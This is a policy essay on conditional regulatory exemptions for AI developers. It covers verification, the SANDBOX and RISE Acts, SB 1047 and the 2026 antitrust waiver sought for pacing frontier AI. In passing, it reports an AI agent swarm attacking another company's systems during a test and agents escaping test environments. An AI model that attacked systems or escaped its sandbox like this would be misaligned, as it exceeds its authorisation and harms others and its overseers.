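# Conditional exemptions from rules granted on developers' unilateral commitments, and how the commitments are verified

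## What a conditional exemption is

A conditional exemption releases a named party from a rule that still binds others, because of something that party has promised or declared. The regulator, government or international body that waives the rule is the granting authority, and the company or state that benefits is the exemption holder. The holder's promise is often a unilateral commitment, which it declares on its own, for instance in a letter or a published policy, without an exchange of signed obligations. Conditional exemptions appear in nuclear trade, export licensing and competition law. The usual candidates in AI policy are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

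A conditional exemption is a release from an existing rule that an agency grants case by case and that depends on a promise or a declaration. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) call case-by-case releases dispensations and distinguish them from carveouts, which lawmakers write into a rule for a whole category of people or firms. Releases from rules are common. They counted words in US federal law and found about one that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. They also found that US agencies face fewer procedural checks when they lift an obligation than when they impose one, so an agency can grant an exemption based on a weak promise with little scrutiny.

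### The five parts

A complete conditional exemption has a rule, a power to waive it, a promise from the developer, a way to check that the promise is kept, and a way to reinstate the rule. A hypothetical case shows how these parts fit together.

Suppose a country has a rule that every company training general-purpose AI models needs a licence, which takes nine months to obtain. A small lab, Marram, wants to start work now. The licensing statute gives the regulator the power to waive the rule for a developer whose conduct serves the purpose of the licence. Without that power, the regulator could not excuse Marram, whatever the lab promised. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, states in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) that agencies cannot issue waivers unless the law authorises them, expressly or by implication.

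Marram's chief executive then promises the regulator in writing that until the end of 2028 the lab will not use more than 10^26 computing operations to train any one model. (SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier models, used the same threshold, according to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee.) A promise counts as a condition only if breaking it ends the exemption or allows the authority to end it. If the regulator merely notes Marram's assurance in its letter, Marram may be able to break its word and stay exempt.

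Checking starts with a baseline declaration, the holder's statement of its facilities, models or stocks at the outset, against which the authority compares later conduct. Marram declares 4,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and in practice gets about 40% of that speed. To reach the limit it would need

10^26 ÷ (4,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 62.5 million seconds,

or about 723 days. If it quietly rented another 36,000 chips, the same run would take 72 days. An annual on-site review, meaning an inspection at the holder's premises to which the holder has agreed in advance, would be frequent enough for the declared chips and could miss the larger run altogether, particularly if the rented chips sat in somebody else's building. Verification therefore means gathering evidence that the holder does not solely control, such as a chip supplier's sales records or a utility's figures for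 electricity use.

A waived rule may be restored through revocation, in which the authority decides to end the exemption, or through snapback, in which the rule returns automatically unless the authority votes to keep it waived. If the authority hesitates, the rule returns only under snapback. Neither mechanism can untrain a model, so Marram would need a licence from then on but would still have whatever it had built.

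A bill in the US Congress has all five parts. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to let companies test AI products under temporary waivers of federal regulations. It was still only a proposal in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an archived copy from February 2026. Companies could apply for waivers of practically any federal agency regulation, but Kraus (2026) points out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the waivers would not cover federal statutes, state laws or consumers' rights to sue. The agency responsible for the regulation would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days, and would be treated as having no objection if it did not respond in time. A company that is refused could appeal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would make the final decision. Kraus notes that this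 office could also apply for waivers itself and then rule on its own appeal.

A waiver would take effect only after the company signed a written agreement on how it would reduce the risks the agency had listed. The promise would therefore be more than a unilateral commitment, but the arrangement is otherwise an ordinary conditional exemption. The company would have to report any harmful incident within 72 hours, file reports near the beginning, middle and end of the term, and open its records on request. These checks are the bill's weakest part because nearly all the evidence would come from the company. If the company broke the agreement, it would have at least 30 days to fix the breach before the office could revoke the waiver. Each term would last two years, with up to four renewals. The office would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was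 in uncorrected breach, so by default the waiver would continue and the ordinary rules would not snap back.

During the waiver, the company would be immune from enforcement of the waived regulation only as long as it kept to the agreement. Protection that applies as long as the holder meets listed requirements is called a safe harbour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a narrower safe harbour, which would reduce penalties or grant immunity for companies that find their own violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them.

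### What it is not

An ordinary licence is a way of complying with a rule. Anyone who meets the criteria can have one, and the licensee remains subject to the licensing regime. Marram is outside that regime for as long as its exemption lasts. A document's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an ordinary licence or an exemption. Coglianese and colleagues list "licenses" alongside "waivers", "variances" and "no-action letters" among the labels agencies give to dispensations, and they look instead at whether the document relieves a specific party of a duty.

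A developer writes a unilateral commitment alone, so it can choose vague wording and may later reinterpret or withdraw the commitment. A negotiated treaty, by contrast, binds both sides to a text that neither can change alone, and each side can hold the other to it. Because the exemption itself is the granting authority's main leverage over the developer, its drafting matters a great deal.

Exemptions based on a firm's size do not require a promise. Under the US Affordable Care Act, a business with fewer than 50 full-time employees does not have to provide health insurance. In May 2026 the European Union's institutions agreed on similar relief under the AI Act. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* describes lighter registration and documentation duties for firms with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue. A firm that outgrows such a limit loses the relief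 but has not broken a promise. The same is true of exemptions for other categories, such as one for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In August 2026 the White House told US companies that these models would stay outside its voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption did not depend on any promise by the Chinese developers.

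A voluntary pledge, by contrast, involves a promise but no waived rule. In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The companies may have hoped for lighter regulation later, but they received no exemption that could be withdrawn if they fell short. The White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), also granted no exemption.

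### Declarations of fact and promises of conduct

People use the word "commitment" for both declarations of present fact, such as "This model lacks the capability," and promises of future conduct, such as "We will not test." Using one word for both obscures the fact that they need different evidence.

An early version of SB 1047 offered an exemption based on a developer's declaration of fact. A developer could claim relief from duties under the bill by determining that it could reasonably rule out that a model had a "hazardous capability", or might come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modification. The bill's drafters later called this the limited duty exemption. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments to eliminate it. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the removal raised costs without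 making anyone safer.

An authority can test a declaration of this kind as soon as it receives it. Evaluators can set the model dangerous tasks and see whether it fails, and the developer can submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. But evaluators may miss a capability because they lack skill, and better prompting or further training may bring it out. In the 2023 White House commitments, the companies themselves described capability evaluation as an open area of scientific inquiry. So a developer can make the declaration honestly and be wrong, and even a correct declaration goes out of date once somebody modifies the model.

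When a state promises not to test a weapon, there is not yet any compliance to check. The authority can look at the state's motives and past behaviour, but evidence that it is keeping the promise builds up only over time, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely monitoring was to detect a breach. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that Marram will exceed its limit this year. If the regulator's monitoring would catch 90% of breaches, a year without an alarm lowers the probability that Marram exceeded the limit to about 2%. If the monitoring would catch only 30%, a year without an alarm lowers it only to about 15%.

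Most real exemptions combine declared facts with promises. Marram declares that it has 4,000 chips and promises to keep to its limit, but that promise is hard to monitor if the declaration is false. Similarly, an applicant under the SANDBOX Act would first describe its product, its criminal record and the foreseeable risks, then sign an agreement about its conduct.

### Why authorities grant them

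Granting a waiver can be quicker than amending a regulation, which makes waivers useful in an emergency, as when the US Food and Drug Administration authorised coronavirus tests for emergency use in 2020. Officials make a similar argument about AI. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said in August 2026 that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" going through the process, The Straits Times reported. Even if he is right, fixed promises have the same problem. Marram's limit of 10^26 operations will restrict capability less each year as developers learn to get more out of the same computing.

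Authorities also grant exemptions because they lack the expertise to write a good rule, while the developer knows its own systems. EU officials said in May 2026 that the AI Act's rules were "moving faster than the standards needed to support them", according to The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions*. They responded by postponing rules for everyone, without asking for promises in return. An authority that relies on a promise still needs expertise. Before the US Federal Communications Commission let Google run a radar-based motion sensor above the normal power limits, it determined that the device had minimal potential to interfere with other users of the spectrum. An authority unable to make that finding would also have had trouble checking a promise about interference.

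Sometimes the party is outside the authority's jurisdiction. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, opened nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Carnegie Endowment, *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*, 2008). An exemption can be all an authority has to offer such a party in exchange for restraint. This bargaining is more troubling within a regulator's own jurisdiction, where Coglianese and colleagues warn that agencies can use waivers to extract concessions they have no legal power to demand.

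The holder of a conditional exemption usually benefits at once and keeps or breaks its promise later. Suppliers could begin trading with India before it had filed the declaration of its civil nuclear facilities. Coglianese and colleagues argue that regulators tend to give short-term benefits more weight than distant harm, and that the firms asking for relief are better organised than the people who would be harmed. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, US officials had come to routinely grant deepwater drillers exemptions, mostly from tests of blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency. They approved more only days before the accident. The exemptions appear to have contributed to the disaster, though the case illustrates habitual approval more than broken promises. Granting exemptions for short terms helps only if someone reassesses them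 at each renewal.

### Questions for judging an exemption

These questions apply to exemptions under discussion and to those already in force. Nearly all of them arise with the 2026 export restriction on two Anthropic models.

1. Should the authority waive the rule at all? Does the law allow it, would the promised conduct achieve what the rule is for, and would similar parties get the same treatment? If many of them would qualify, ACUS advises considering a change to the rule itself.
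2. What form should the exemption take, and how long should it last?
3. Does the text make the promise a condition or only mention it, and could two people reading it agree on what would count as a breach?
4. What gives the promise legal force, and who could enforce it?
5. Has the holder agreed to inspections? Of which sites and records, and at how much notice?
6. If inspectors cannot get in, could outsiders detect a breach by their own means, and how likely would they be to miss one?
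7. Where the holder is an AI developer, which of its statements can anyone else check, and with what access to its models and computing?
8. What does the holder lose if it breaks the promise, who decides, and would the authority really be willing to take the exemption back?

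## Whether to waive the rule at all: the antitrust exemption AI companies asked for in 2026

An authority has to decide whether to grant an exemption before choosing its form. It should ask what harm the rule prevents and whether the promised conduct would prevent that harm as well. It should also ask whether a narrower waiver, or no waiver, would give the applicant what it needs, who would lose by being left out, and who else would demand the same treatment.

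Marram, the hypothetical lab, does fairly well on the second of these tests. The licence exists to stop companies building dangerous models, and a limit on computing makes Marram less likely to build one. The exemption from competition law that AI companies sought in September 2026 does much worse, because the companies wanted permission to do roughly what that law forbids.

### The request

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic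 countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

Amodei acknowledged that the second step was legally difficult. The government would not have to take part in the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Miller (2026) describes the request as one for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which is more than "conversations" suggests. Such limits could apply to the computing used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. The request may also have grown, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption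 Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Miller reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. They backed pacing more clearly than they backed the waiver. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and said OpenAI would admit evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. This weakened the case for a waiver, since an applicant should normally show that it can't do the useful work without one.

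Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators whether or not the waiver was granted. That is to its credit, but it also means an authority granting the waiver would have had to make the evaluators a condition. Otherwise Anthropic could have dismissed them later and kept its freedom to coordinate.

### The harm that competition law prevents

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals that agree to produce less can charge more or give customers less for the same price, and an agreement to improve products more slowly can have the same effect. For example, subscribers could keep paying $20 a month but get next year's model a year late, and no company would lose customers over the delay because all of them would be late. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing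 commercial advantage". That is attractive for safety because no lab would fall behind its rivals by being cautious, but an antitrust enforcer would see rivals agreeing to protect their positions.

US courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. They treat some kinds, including price fixing and bare restrictions of output, as illegal per se and condemn them without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight expects this choice to decide the outcome for a pacing agreement, because a court that considered the agreement a bare restriction of output would be unlikely to accept any safety justification. Companies that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable are in a much better legal position than companies that agree with each other to slow down.

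### Whether the promise prevents that harm

Supporters of pacing can reply that preventing a catastrophe is not a restriction of output. They can argue that a model that may escape its operators' control is a defective product, and that holding it back is like holding back an untested drug. They can also argue that a disaster would reduce output far more than a delay would. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

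This is a good economic argument if the risk is anywhere near that large, but a weaker legal one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding among members by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider a defence that competition itself was dangerous. The argument also supports some limits better than others. Rivals that agree to hold back any model that fails a given safety test are withholding something close to a defective product, but a cap on everyone's training computation would hold back safe models too.

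So the promise would prevent a different, possibly much larger, harm from the one the rule exists to prevent, while somewhat reducing competition. Antitrust agencies are badly placed to approve that trade-off because they have no general power to waive the Sherman Act, and Mondaq points out that an agency cannot create a statutory exemption by interpreting the law. Congress can create an exemption or delegate the power to do so. Under the Defense Production Act, for instance, the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up an agreement in 2020 that let rival medical suppliers coordinate and gave them a defence against antitrust claims.

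A pacing agreement might also fail to achieve its purpose. Suppose four leading labs agree to delay a dangerous capability by 12 months, and a fifth developer, which has not joined, is five months behind them. The fifth developer would then reach the capability only about five months after the four labs could have, a shorter delay than the year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

Two former antitrust enforcers doubted that the companies needed to coordinate. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, argued that existing law deals with dangerous and unvetted products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in the same years, said that AI firms can make safe products without coordinating and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Their view is convincing for warnings and shared test methods but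 weaker for the pace of development, because a lab that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that carry on. According to Tom's Hardware, the leading labs had signed a statement in July describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The labs had an obvious interest in saying so, but they do have an incentive not to slow down alone.

### Who is left out, and who would ask next

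Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, said three days after the essay appeared that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". A moat, in business slang, is whatever keeps competitors out. Ferguson was objecting to the combination, in which an exemption would let the largest labs agree on a pace that suited them and regulation would then impose the cost of evaluators and audits on everyone else. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this raising rivals' costs, since a constraint that Anthropic accepts voluntarily becomes an advantage once the state extends it to competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that the burden would strangle start-ups. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had similarly accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that favoured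 it.

Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies worried that a waiver might strengthen the biggest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

The American Conservative quotes Amodei's answer that regulating all US frontier companies would be the most effective way to pace development because it would also cover unwilling companies. This addresses the complaint that insiders would get special treatment but not the complaint about costs, although lawmakers could reduce much of that problem by applying the duties only to the largest developers. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason not to let the applicants decide who may join and what the limits are, but it does not show that the danger is invented.

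Other industries would ask for the same treatment. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts, and its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prints some of their answers without names. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards on the pretext of safety. Another warned that accepting one benefit unrelated to competition as a justification would invite many more. Congress could limit the precedent by requiring proof of a catastrophic risk that no company can reduce alone. Nearly every industry could cite safety, but few could meet that standard.

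### What the companies can do without a waiver

The most specific alternative is a business review letter from the Justice Department. A company describes its proposed conduct in writing and supplies the relevant documents, and it must disclose fully and truthfully. The Antitrust Division may ask for more information and make its own enquiries. It then states whether it presently intends to challenge the conduct, or declines to take a position, and publishes the request and its reply. In 2000 the Division used such a letter to clear an exchange of cybersecurity information organised by the Electric Power Research Institute.

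Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI proposed to tell each other within 48 hours whenever an agent escaped from a test environment, and never to discuss release dates. A favourable letter would cover that exchange. If their staff began comparing release dates, their conduct would no longer match the facts they had declared, and the letter would stop protecting them. The declared facts work much like a baseline declaration, but the Division does not routinely inspect companies to see whether those facts still hold, so it might not learn of the change.

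Even after issuing a letter, the Division can change its mind. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also still sue, although Mondaq notes that a court may find the agencies' guidance persuasive. The Division reviews only proposed conduct, which is a problem for companies that have already started working together. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that OpenAI had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

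Two days after Lehane spoke, Stanley Woodward, the head of the Antitrust Division, said that any frontier lab with a concern could have a meeting and that none had asked for one. An authority has good reason to refuse a broad waiver to companies that have not yet tried the narrow route. The companies could fairly answer that the narrow route is slow, and one of the Chamber's experts asked for prompt replies. The agencies can act quickly when they choose to, as in March 2020, when they promised to answer requests about the coronavirus response within seven days.

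The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint ventures, including those for research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of the usual three times that amount. If subscribers had lost $200 million, for example, a notified venture would owe them $200 million instead of $600 million. Labs could use the Act for a joint project on detecting deceptive models. They could not safely use it for an agreement to pace development, because the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research and development.

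In a narrower 2014 policy statement on cyber-threat information, the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by properly sharing technical information, such as the signatures of an attack or the defences against it. By analogy, a lab could warn its rivals about a new way of defeating a model's safeguards. The statement does not cover output or strategic plans, so it would not help two labs that agreed to postpone their next models until March. Woodward said in September that the administration was considering updating the statement to address AI.

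The agencies' general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors included a safety zone for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. They were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and in mid-November most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption, though many still wanted guidance. A new safety zone would probably do little for the companies that asked for the waiver. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has proposed a 25% threshold for research collaborations. Four of the largest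 developers together would almost certainly exceed that.

Together, these routes cover warnings, testing methods and joint safety research, which is most of what "safety conversations" would ordinarily mean, but none of them safely covers a joint limit on the pace of development. The tests therefore support refusing the general waiver and answering specific proposals quickly. The White House accord of September granted no exemption. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord dealt with internal controls, audits and board oversight at six AI companies.

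### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, before the agencies had acted, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs object to competitors deciding the matter among themselves and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

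The plaintiffs rely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. This may not be enough, because since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to plead facts that suggest an actual agreement, and "Dario is right" does not specify a pace or a limit. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is more useful to them, though it described work on risks and did not mention slowing down. The plaintiffs would also have to show what subscribers lost. As of 20 September, only the complaint had been filed, and no court had ruled on it.

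They also use the request for a waiver as evidence. They argue that Amodei asked because the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and that the companies showed intent by going ahead without permission. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that companies do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly petitioning the government, but this does not protect a slowdown they start before the government answers. Using an open request as evidence against the applicant may also lead other companies to coordinate quietly instead, which is worse for any authority that wants to attach conditions.

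Anthropic has since put more weight on legislation. Its draft federal bill, which leaked in the autumn, left out the pacing proposals. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the proposals were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. If Congress set the limits, each lab could slow down by obeying the statute, without needing an agreement with its rivals or a waiver to make one.

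## Choosing the form of the exemption

The legal forms an authority can use to waive a rule differ mainly in who judges the developer's claim, and when. The developer can judge it alone, a court can judge it after someone sues, or an agency can judge it before the exemption starts. An agency can also cap what the developer does under the exemption, as US regulators do with driverless cars.

### Self-classification

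In self-classification, a developer decides that a rule does not apply to it and records its reasons. The limited duty exemption in early drafts of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), worked this way. Under the draft of 5 June 2024, a developer could exempt a model before training it if it concluded that the model would be no more capable than one that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities or another that already had the exemption. The developer would then send a certificate explaining its conclusion to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. The bill gave the Division no power to approve or reject the certificate and set no expiry date.

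Letting labs exempt a model by comparing it with other exempt models could have spread mistakes. If one lab wrongly exempted a model without testing it, a second lab could have cited that exemption to exempt an equally capable model, also without testing.

The developer would have signed the certificate under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* lists the meaning of perjury among the four most significant points that opponents misrepresented. A developer that made a good-faith error would have stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's ordinary duties. But the exemption would not have protected a developer that overlooked a foreseeable risk, such as one the maker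 of a comparable model had already identified. That developer would have breached every duty it skipped. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the civil penalty could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

In its bill analysis *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supported abolishing the exemption partly because it agreed with the California Chamber of Commerce that developers could not assess a model that did not yet exist. The Chamber called this a catch-22, because a developer had to train the model to learn whether the model qualified but could not train it until it knew. This overstated the problem, since a developer that was unsure could have accepted the ordinary duties, trained and tested the model, and claimed the exemption afterwards.

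The committee also argued that the bill treated every model above a computing threshold as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely. Yet its analysis conceded that models of that size might turn out to be harmless. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi defended the exemption as a guard against such false positives, since a developer whose model was behind others known to be safe only had to point that out. The committee instead proposed letting the Division change the threshold by regulation from 2027, which would have been slower but would have moved the judgement from the developer to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so California tried neither approach.

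The European Union's AI Act includes a form of self-classification. The Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including hiring and credit scoring, and treats systems built for them as high-risk, with duties on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. Software that puts job applicants' CVs into a standard layout could qualify, but not if it also profiles the applicants, because the Act always treats profiling for a listed use as high-risk.

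Under Article 6(4), the provider must document its assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to national authorities on request. The assessment has no fixed term. A national authority can evaluate the system and, if it finds that the system is high-risk, require the provider to comply. The authority can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

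In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty for systems that providers had themselves classified as exempt, but the provisional deal of 7 May 2026 kept it, which Mondaq describes as closing a potential loophole. Registration matters because an authority can request the documentation only for systems it knows about. The deal also postponed the high-risk rules for standalone systems to 2 December 2027. The duties that a provider avoids by classifying its system as low-risk do not apply until then, so there is little evidence of how honestly providers will use Article 6(3).

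### A safe harbour from lawsuits

A safe harbour can remove some of a developer's liability while leaving its duties in place. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) in the U.S. Senate that June to protect developers whose products are used by licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers. Under the bill, if a radiologist relied on an AI tool that missed a tumour, the patient could still sue the radiologist but generally not the developer.

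In return, the developer would have to publish two documents before releasing the product and keep them up to date. One is a model card, which describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The other is a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions the product receives and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training. The developer could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justified each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known failures. It would have no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct, and people could still sue it for fraud under state law.

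No agency would review these documents. A court would decide whether the developer had met the terms, and only after a client had sued. The developer also would not have to apply for the exemption, which makes the RISE Act closer to what Coglianese and colleagues call a carveout than to a waiver for one party.

The immunity has no end date, but a developer can lose it for a particular harm. For example, a developer might discover on 1 March that its tool misreads images from one brand of scanner. It has until 31 March to update its documents. If it fails to do so and a patient is harmed on 10 April because the radiologist had no warning, the developer is not immune. If the tool makes an unrelated mistake on the same day, the developer keeps its immunity because the missing update did not cause that harm.

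This is a weak incentive to keep the documents accurate, and the standard for them is also weak. A model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so a thin one would meet the standard if the whole industry published thin ones. The bill also calls on developers to disclose errors but doesn't require them to reduce those errors. A company could report that its tool misses one tumour in five and still be immune, unless a court found it reckless to sell such a tool. Senator Cynthia Lummis answers, in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), that professionals remain responsible for their advice and need the disclosures to choose their tools well. This works best for a large hospital with staff who can test a product. A doctor in a small practice may have little choice but to trust the model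 card.

California's SB 813 originally offered AI developers a legal defence if a private organisation certified them. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* describes the 2025 version, under which the state attorney general would appoint private organisations for three-year terms to certify AI models and applications. A certified developer would get an affirmative defence against lawsuits over harm, so it could defeat a claim by proving that it met the terms of the defence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an organisation applying to be a certifier would have to submit a plan showing how it would audit developers, learn of incidents and decide how long a certificate should last.

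Certification would have given courts an expert opinion formed before the harm occurred, which the RISE Act does not provide. It would also have made the protection depend on the certifier's standards. A developer that can choose among several certifiers has a reason to prefer a lenient one, even if none of them has a financial stake in the developer. The Reason Foundation saw another danger, that private certifiers might acquire coercive powers. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected when FINRA, the private body that oversees US stockbrokers, expelled a firm without adequate government supervision.

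SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), but lawmakers had rewritten it. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) shows that by January the bill was about a state commission on AI standards and "independent verification organizations". The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the enacted law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. Its description lists independent assessments of AI systems, requirements for the organisations that carry them out, and working groups on standards, but no defence against lawsuits. Without that defence, an assessment provides verification but no exemption, although a developer might still use a favourable one in court as evidence that it took care.

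The software industry group BSA criticised SB 813 for doing too little to ensure that the verifiers are competent. That would have been a more serious fault in the original bill, under which a poor assessment could have denied an injured person the right to compensation.

### A temporary waiver on application

An agency can instead examine each applicant and waive the rule for a fixed time. Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act would use this form for AI products. US export officials do something similar when they approve a foreign buyer as a "validated end user", which can then receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

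The *SANDBOX Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would require an applicant to persuade the agency that the benefits of its product outweighed the risks. These benefits include new jobs and the efficiency of the applicant's own business. Some definitions favour the applicant. For example, the bill defines a "risk of economic damage" as a risk of "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, so an AI financial adviser that might lose its clients' savings would arguably pose no such risk. The agency could still object if it expected the adviser to mislead people.

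If the agency refused and the applicant appealed, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would have 60 days to decide whether the appeal "sufficiently addresses" the agency's concerns. Public Citizen, a consumer group, criticised the office's power to override the agency, according to Storyboard18. The group also warned that the bill would treat Americans as "test subjects", while Cruz said it was "not a free pass". An appeal is useful when an agency is too cautious, but an office that can itself apply for waivers is likely to give the agency's safety concerns too little weight. Most of the benefit of an appeal would remain if an independent panel heard it, or if the office could only ask the agency to reconsider.

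With four renewals, a two-year waiver could last ten years. Steptoe's *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI* points out that the bill expressly permits revocation only when the company breaks its agreement. Suppose a company kept to every term, but its chatbot for a clinic turned out to give dangerous advice to people with a rare disease. The director could refuse to renew the waiver because circumstances had changed, but the renewal might be more than a year away. An agency could address this by requiring the company, in the agreement, to suspend the product if a serious new hazard appears. Continuing to run the chatbot would then be a breach, though the company would still have 30 days to correct it.

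The bill would also use the waivers as trials for permanent deregulation. Each year the director would recommend that Congress amend or repeal regulations that companies had safely operated without. The results could mislead Congress, because every company in the programme would have volunteered and would be following an agreement to reduce its risks. Their good record would not show that other companies would be safe without either the regulation or an agreement.

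The SANDBOX Act and the RISE Act are both still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview* and *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. Each bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### A capped exemption with reporting terms

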